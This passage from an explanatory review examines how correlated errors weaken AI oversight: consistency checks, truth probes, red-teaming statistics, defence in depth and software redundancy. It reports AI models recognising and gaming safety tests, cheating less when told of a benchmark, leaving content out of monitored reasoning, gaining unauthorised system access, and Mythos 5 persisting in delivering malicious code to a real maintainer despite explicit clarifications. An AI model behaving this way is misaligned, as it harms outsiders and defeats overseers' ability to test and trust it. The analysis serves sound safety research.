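| Mass-mean probe, trained on both | 5% / 73% | 21% / 47% | 34% / 26% |
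| Logistic probe, trained on one claim | 62% / 12% | 60% / 16% | 59% / 17% |
| Logistic probe, trained on both | 37% / 25% | 39% / 23% | 37% / 30% |

Training on both claims lowered the certified share in five of the six comparisons and raised the share of shared flips in the same five. For mass-mean probes on questions about a passage, the most extreme case, the floor certified only 5% of the shared errors.

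This is the main weakness of checking for contradictions. If a checker has learned to treat opposites consistently, most of its errors are flips, so the floor approaches zero no matter how many errors two such checkers share. Detectors that compare several samples of an answer miss repeated errors for much the same reason.

The table does not show whether training removed shared errors or only hid them, because it gives proportions instead of counts. In the example of 100 pairs, the floor would be zero whether training corrected the 6 shared double acceptances, leaving 4 shared errors, or turned all 6 into shared flips, leaving 10.

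A higher floor does not mean more shared error either. On the claims about whether one text follows from another, the median pair of logistic probes had a higher floor than the median pair of mass-mean probes (2.9% against 1.4%) but less false agreement (8.3% against 12.3%). An overseer who picked the pair with the lower floor would have picked the one with more false agreement.

Errors that produce no contradiction can be detected in other ways. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models' probes accepted by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. With logistic probes, this placed a random shared error above a random correct claim 77% of the time. With mass-mean probes, a detector trained on known shared errors did so 82% of the time on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but 64% of the time on unseen sets. Using both models' activity worked no better than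 using the better model's alone, so the signal comes from each model's own errors, not from the fact that they are shared.

### Pairing different families

Overseers often try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a checker from another model family. With mass-mean probes, this lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

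The formula for two checks explains why so little changed. If both checkers accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the checker from the other family accepts 25% of false claims instead, that share is 9.5% even at the lower correlation.

Something like this happened in the experiment. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, cross-family pairs still had less correlated errors than same-family pairs, but with logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4% for both. Across all pairs and sets of claims, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer therefore learns much less from knowing the models' families than from testing the pair.

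These results concern two models judging fixed claims in one step. Errors may be more correlated when one model checks text another wrote. The floor also depends on well-made complements, because if both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both would be counted as sharing an error.

### Inconsistency that still signals error

Current models still contradict themselves often enough for the contradictions to be useful for finding errors. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. By this law, the chance of an event is the average of its chances under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is.

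One test item gives the track records of several news sources and their reports on whether a textile plant will close. Given those records, one newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The chance that the plant closes is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He then measured the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the answer its other numbers implied. A gap of 0.5 is about 12 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Every item had a known correct answer, so he could compare the gaps with the actual errors.

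In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this link is automatic, because when two answers for the same number differ, at least one must be wrong. The direct answer was usually less accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the implied answer was usually less accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gap is therefore a reason to distrust both answers, but it doesn't show how to correct either one.

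Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that persist across wordings from gaps that don't. He detected persistent inconsistency in four of the seven models: Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, to a small extent, GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison with errors used a single wording, so it mixes both kinds of gap and does not show how well persistent inconsistency alone predicts error.

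Large gaps, the warning sign of error, were rarest in the most consistent models. Out of 130 comparisons, Gemini had 25 gaps above 0.5, which accounted for about 44% of its total error, calculated by multiplying the number of cases by their average error. GPT-6.1 Sol had 2 such gaps and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4, accounting for about 3% and 5% of their total errors. Roughly half of GPT-6.1 Sol's total error was in answers with gaps of at most 0.1. Some of that error is only a matter of interpretation, because many items used words such as "usually" where the correct answer depended on a hidden number. Even so, as we would expect from the work on flips, an inconsistent answer is good evidence of error, but consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

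The experiment provides little evidence about error correlation between models, because Potash did not check whether they made errors on the same items. The gaps tended to go in opposite directions for Haiku and Gemini, which he takes as a sign that the causes are specific to each model.

### Making a forecaster more consistent

If inconsistent forecasts are more often wrong, making them consistent might improve accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested this on forecasts of real events. It measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election will lose money to someone who bets against both.

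More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Some types of inconsistency were much more strongly correlated with error than others. For inconsistency in conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.92. For pairs of opposite questions, they were 0.60 and 0.67 on one set of questions but −0.36 and −0.13 on the other.

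Paleka and colleagues then built a system that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system used, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

The two results are compatible if better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, but their consistency doesn't cause their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better, so after such training, passing the checks could stop being evidence of accurate forecasting.

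Repairing contradictions works better when the errors are scattered. Lin and colleagues took a model's answers about the order of events or places, found the order that best fitted them, and reversed the answers that conflicted with it. This recovered the true order when errors were sparse, because the correct answers outnumbered the false ones. This method cannot help if the false answers are already consistent with each other.

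### Searching for truth inside a model

A more ambitious use of consistency is to find what a model represents as true, even when its answers are false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which runs the model on each yes-or-no question in a set twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It subtracts the average activity for each answer word, to remove the effect of the word itself. A probe then converts what remains into p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is the true answer, and p⁻, the probability that "No" is.

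The probe never sees a correct answer. Training adjusts it to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from outputting 50% every time.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

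Burns and colleagues based the method on the premise that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved this premise false by showing that any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, can achieve the best possible result. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the quantity is zero.

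A probe that gets every question wrong, swapping true and false on every pair, scores as well on the training quantity as one that gets every question right. In their tests, Burns and colleagues decided which side meant "true" by choosing the one that gave higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a probe that had learned only whether the text ended in "Yes" or "No". It scored better on the training quantity than any probe that tracked truth, so choosing the probe with the best score would have selected a useless one.

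The proof shows only that such probes can exist, but experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that training often finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

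Adding more consistency rules may not solve this. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent what many different people believe, because this helps predict what those people write. The beliefs of a political group or a famous person can be as logically consistent as the truth. The Alice experiment does not prove that the probes found such a belief, since the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

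Newer methods have the same problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Although the task was to identify accurate statements, nearly all the methods sorted them better by political leaning than by accuracy. Only some methods that combined many probes avoided this. *Internal coherence maximization*, which searches for labels that fit together and predict one another, also depends on which concepts are prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested it on pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't include mentioning the sun.

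If the same false feature were the most prominent one in two models, probes on both could be consistent and agree with each other while being wrong about the same claims. These experiments did not measure how often that happens. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

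## What red-teaming can and cannot find

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, before other people come across them. Unlike a check for contradictions, it can expose a fault that a model shows consistently, if the testers recognise the behaviour as bad. How much it finds depends on how failures are spread across contexts, and correlation between failures can make them easier or harder to find.

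### Broad and narrow faults

If a fault appears in a fraction f of contexts, n tests on randomly chosen contexts have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding it. Ten tests have a 97% chance of finding a fault present in 30% of contexts, but a 10% chance of finding one present in 1%. Finding the rarer fault with 95% probability takes about 300 tests.

A failure shared by many contexts is therefore quick to find and easy to reproduce, and developers may be able to remove it everywhere with one fix. But correlated failures can also be confined to contexts that nobody tests. A million questions about road trips, for example, would probably not have exposed the model trained on poisoned fish recipes. The figure of 300 tests assumes that the tests can cover any context. Fixes can be just as narrow, as with Anthropic's training on dilemmas that resembled its blackmail tests.

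Sampling consistency affects whether testers should try more prompts or repeat the same ones. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of runs. The first always fails in 1% of contexts and never elsewhere, while the second fails on 1% of runs in every context. Running 300 different prompts once each gives testers a 95% chance of seeing a failure in either model. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives the same chance for the second model but only a 26% chance for the first, because repeating a prompt on the first model always gives the same result. However, once testers find a failure in the first model, they can reproduce it every time.

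The same arithmetic affects published attack success rates, the share of attempts that make a model misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average chance that a single attempt succeeded hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chance varied much more between prompts. This variation affects the results when a study makes many attempts per prompt and counts the best one. If every prompt works on 10% of attempts, almost all will work at least once in 50 attempts, but if a tenth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. A more consistent model can therefore look safer under repeated attack even if it fails just as often on single attempts.

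Chouldechova and colleagues treat a red team's success rate as an estimate that has meaning only for a stated set of goals, kind of attacker and definition of success. Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause a failure, so their success rate does not measure how often ordinary users will encounter it.

### When 3,000 tests count as 98

A model that passes every test in a suite may still fail on other inputs. If n independent tests find no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n. At that failure rate, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n tests. With 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%.

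Few suites contain 3,000 independent tests. Suppose evaluators write 30 scenarios and turn each into a family of 100 prompts by changing names, wording and details. If failures within a family have a correlation of 0.3, each family counts as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 3.3 independent tests, by the same formula used for a panel's effective votes. The whole suite then counts as about 98 tests, so the bound rises to about 3%.

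This could happen if 9.5% of all possible scenarios trigger a fault and the model fails on 32% of the prompts in those scenarios, which makes its overall failure rate 3%. A hundred prompts in a faulty scenario would almost certainly expose the fault, but there is a 5% chance that none of the suite's 30 scenarios is faulty. Writing more prompts for the same scenarios would hardly help, because even with 1,000 prompts per scenario, the suite would be equivalent to 100 independent tests instead of 98.

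When no test has failed, the evaluators cannot estimate the correlation, because every family has a perfect score and that is compatible with any correlation. They must assume a value, and that value largely determines the result.

| Assumed correlation within a family | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
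| 0.3 | 98 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correlation alone does not fully determine the bound. If failure rates varied smoothly between families (following a beta distribution), a correlation of 0.3 would give a bound of about 1% instead of 3%.

A model with perfect framing consistency responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, so 3,000 prompts that reword 30 scenarios amount to only 30 tests. Evaluators who reuse the same suite on a more consistent model should therefore draw weaker conclusions from a clean result, unless they add new scenarios.

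Real failures can cluster in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in evaluations built by one partner, where the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Very few of those transcripts can have involved the same mistake, so 4 in 481 million is not the failure rate to expect in the next misconfigured evaluation. The relevant rate is the one among transcripts like those four. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked the set that contained the fourth.

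### Estimating what nobody has found

Testers who have found some failures can use them to estimate how many remain. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types of failure that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next test shows a new type of failure ≈ types seen once / number of tests.

Suppose 1,000 tests produce 50 failures. One type appears 30 times, another 14 times, and six types appear once each. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure is 6/1,000, or 0.6%, because only six of the 1,000 tests would have revealed a new type if they had been run last. Every other failure was of a type that another test also produced.

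Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply this estimate to the decision to release software. They treat each beta tester's report as a random draw from the future users, so the estimate becomes the chance that a user meets a defect nobody has reported. It requires no assumption about how many defects there are or how common each one is, but the draws must be independent and come from the real users. It also requires a record of how many people met each defect, because a list that records each bug once would make every defect look rare.

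The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 draws averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true chance of 27.7%. But it was too low in 47% of individual samples, and in 11% after 100 draws. It also falls to zero when no defect type has appeared exactly once, so 1,000 tests without a failure would give an estimate of 0%, while the rule of 3/n gives an upper bound of 0.3%.

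Estimating the chance of unseen failures from the types seen only once assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, and red-teaming prompts are not. At best, the estimate gives the chance that one more test of the same kind will reveal a new type of failure. Clustered tests can also make it too low. Suppose the only type of failure found appears on 40 prompts, all from one of 30 scenario families. It does not count as seen once, so the estimate is zero. Counting families instead of prompts gives 1/30, or about 3%. The more consistently a model fails across rewordings, the more easily counting prompts hides the evidence that other failures remain.

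The estimate also describes only the version tested. Suppose a known defect stops 20% of users at the login screen. Fixing it lets those users into the rest of the program, where they may encounter defects that the earlier reports could not contain. Retraining a model after red-teaming raises the same problem, since the new model may fail in ways the old one did not.

More hopefully, there may be few types of failure to find. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) propose that within one bounded use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, failures fall into a small number of recurring patterns. They suggest that the number of patterns found grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed, up to a ceiling. If so, testers would find the common patterns quickly, and a few targeted fixes would remove most failures.

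Arbuzov and colleagues present this conjecture as an empirical postulate, not a theorem. Their evidence is that published error catalogues are short. One sorts the errors of 83 models into 17 categories, and in another, two types of error account for 86% of failures on a programming test. But researchers chose those categories, and a broad label can hide many causes. AssertionError, one of the two programming errors, usually means only that the program gave a wrong result. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture still needs to be tested by taking larger and larger samples of failures from one fixed use and counting how many patterns appear.

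Even if the conjecture is right, finding rare patterns would require observing many failures. If discovery follows the proposed limit, finding five more patterns would take about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more would take about 220 times as many. Arbuzov and colleagues expect new kinds of failure to keep appearing indefinitely when use is not bounded.

### Measuring a rare failure

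Testers sometimes know which failure to look for but cannot produce it often enough to measure its rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies a model trained to compare two secret codes safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically contain no failures, so the rate is probably below 0.15%, but testers cannot tell from this whether the training made the failure rarer.

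Their method compares the model before and after the safety training and works in three steps:

1. Amplify the failure. For each possible next token, the method calculates how much the training changed its log-probability, then applies that change in reverse. Reversing it once recovers the original model, and reversing it further makes the failure more common still.
2. Locate a useful setting. The failure should be frequent, but not so frequent that its rate has begun to level off. The method finds this point from how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the original's, without anyone having to label them.
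3. Estimate the original rate. Testers label up to about 1,000 outputs at that setting. The probabilities of the failing outputs show how quickly failures become rarer as the amplification decreases, and the method extends this trend back to the trained model.

For example, if the failure rate is 10% at four steps from the trained model and falls tenfold with each step back, the estimate is 1 in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 cases that they could also measure directly, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

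The trend may not stay straight all the way back to the trained model. A second estimate uses the same outputs and weights each failure by how likely the trained model is to produce it. This was more accurate than extending the trend for short expressions, which fail in one way. For longer programs it was sometimes far off, because a failure can take several forms and amplification did not always reproduce all of them. Extending the trend avoided those large errors.

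The method also requires both versions of the model, access to their token probabilities, and a precise definition of the failure in advance. It measures how often random sampling produces a known failure on the chosen prompts, so it cannot find a fault that appears only on other prompts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by altering a small model's weights, but it also starts from a fixed prompt and a specified event.

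### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. But a model that can detect tests might behave consistently well in them and consistently badly elsewhere, in which case more tests of the same kind would never reveal the fault.

Models now often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release, it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the US level within a few months.

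A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. Whether suspicion changes its behaviour greatly affects what a clean result means. Suppose 1,000 independent tests find no failure, but the model suspected a test in 960 of them. If suspicion has no effect, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.3%. If suspicion might have caused the good behaviour, only the other 40 tests are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound is about 7%.

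Even the count of 40 may be too high, because researchers usually detect suspicion by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes without writing any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

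Showing an effect on behaviour requires changing what the model believes about its situation. AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a more direct experiment. Two Claude models got a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share went from 57% to 53%.

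The result shows that information about a test can change what Fable 5.2 does, but the author calls it tentative and it comes from one environment. Being told about a test is also different from suspecting one, and the line might work as a hint to behave well. The 34% could underestimate the rate in ordinary use, since the model may have suspected a test even without the line. Fable 5.2 did cheat in an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap.

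### Replaying the July incident

AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 gave the institute a rare chance to start an investigation from a failure that had affected real people. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed that run from just before the attack. During a long task, the model's history is periodically replaced with a summary, so the researchers could edit that summary and let the model continue. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions, with no connection to the internet.

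The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. But when they stopped the task and asked it, Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

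The attack was therefore highly consistent across versions of the same context, including versions where the new facts should have stopped it. Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its behavior, so testers who only interviewed it would have missed the fault. The same was true to a lesser extent of several other models. The size of the gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models instead of six.

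The model's mistakes about the maintainer also favoured one conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether he was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that he was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have suggested that he was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers also keep such files. The researchers think training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

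Replaying one incident cannot show how far a fault extends, so the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the model could attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

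In Mythos 5, this fault was broad within hacking challenges, and a few such scenarios would have exposed it. The experiment does not show whether the fault extends to other kinds of work.

The newer Claude models did far better, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of answers, so it could often recognise one without having mentioned it. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models improved because they were better aligned or better at spotting the test. The experiment did not vary suspicion separately.

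A second kind of suspicion could make a model look worse in tests than it is in real use. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. But such statements can be wrong. During the July incident, Mythos 5 called a real person simulated, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that the situation is simulated.

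Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero in the table, but they held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly judged an attack harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 had three runs in each of the 100 scenarios. The upper bound on its attack rate is 1% if all 300 runs were independent, and 3% if the three runs in a scenario always agreed. Both bounds cover only scenarios like these, and they carry over to similar situations in ordinary use only if the model would have acted the same way without suspecting a test.

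## Safety schemes that count on independent failures

Tests cannot rule out every fault, so developers also build safeguards that should stop a failure when it happens. Engineers call using several safeguards in a row "defence in depth", and often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each hole is a condition that defeats one safeguard, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core principles and that Google DeepMind relies on it against misuse.

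If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous cases and fail independently, both miss the same case 0.01% of the time. By the formula for two checks, an error correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 0.31%, roughly 30 times as much. The gap between independent and correlated failure rates widens as more safeguards are added. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. Developers seldom do this calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

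Even a rare shared cause can account for most joint failures, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out. If c is the chance that one cause defeats both safeguards, and q₁ and q₂ are their chances of failing independently otherwise, then

joint failure rate = c + (1 − c)q₁q₂.

If two safeguards each fail independently 1% of the time (q₁ and q₂) and a shared cause defeats both 0.1% of the time (c), both fail together 0.11% of the time, and the shared cause accounts for about nine tenths of those failures. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 0.1%.

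Safeguards for language models do fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks. All 15 pairs that the researchers could measure had positive error correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75. Many of these correlations disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the defences may mostly have struggled with the same hard attacks. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data whether similar mechanisms also contributed.

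### Lessons from redundant software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in systems that take a vote among separately written programs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that shared difficulty makes such programs fail together, and they calculated the effect in a hypothetical example where the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000. A vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, while independence would predict an improvement of more than a hundred thousand times. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. On inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

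*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

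Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. A program normally gives the same output for the same input, so nearly all of these errors would repeat on a rerun. The experiment measured the correlation between programs on the same input.

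About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. Keeping the programmers apart could not prevent them from having the same misconceptions.

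The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had reached the same conclusion as they had. Their reply is convincing on the statistics, but all of these experiments used students and fairly small programs.

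Voting still helped, with groups of three failing at an average rate of 0.004%, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. But some groups did considerably worse than some single programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity*, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with AI-written programs and found that taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would be 173. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed on some inputs. The most common mistake, which many programs shared, was to use the circle through three points where the specification called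 for the smallest circle that contains them.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if teams have to use different methods, such as different ways of testing. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that programs written with methods A and B fail on input x, and let p_A and p_B be their averages over all inputs. Then

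joint failure rate = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

With only one method, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. With two methods, it can be negative if each does well where the other does badly. Suppose programs written with method A fail on 1.9% of geometry inputs and 0.1% of logic inputs, programs written with method B do the reverse, and the two kinds of input are equally common. Every program then fails 1% of the time on average. Two programs written with the same method fail together on about 0.018% of inputs, but a program from A and one from B fail together on only 0.0019%, below the 0.01% expected if failures were independent.

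This shows that deliberate differences can do better than independence, but not that they usually will. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment. Littlewood and colleagues later called the negative result rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

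Dung and Mai asked a similar question about techniques for aligning AI, but answered it by theoretical analysis instead of an experiment. They chose seven techniques and considered whether each of these conditions could defeat them:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable system.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
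- **Early deception:** models start pretending to share human goals early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** someone sets it off, by accident or on purpose.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

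| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People score a model's answers | Capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | A model scores answers using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
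| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
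| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks between AI helpers, which then learn from the combined result | Cost, bad generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three easiest techniques to add to today's training, but they have almost the same weaknesses, so Dung and Mai consider it risky to rely on them alone. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because bad generalisation is the only condition they list that could make both fail. That condition could also cause every other technique except Scientist AI to fail.

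Some of the table's entries are doubtful. Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but they write in the paper's text that it may be prone to both. They expected representation engineering to protect against emergent misalignment because earlier work had linked the problem to "evil" personas inside the model. Li and colleagues later found that removing the direction linked to insecure code made their model's answers worse, so this protection is less certain than it seemed.

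Two techniques can also share a failure condition without failing in the same cases. Suppose a condition holds in 10% of situations, and each technique fails in half of those situations and in no others. If the two fail independently of each other when the condition holds, both fail in 2.5% of all situations, ten times the 0.25% expected if their 5% failure rates were fully independent. If each always works where the other fails, they never fail together. Dung and Mai give no probabilities, so readers cannot tell from their table which of these possibilities applies. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", say that neither list is complete, and leave out safety testing and monitoring.

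### Three ways to oversee a model

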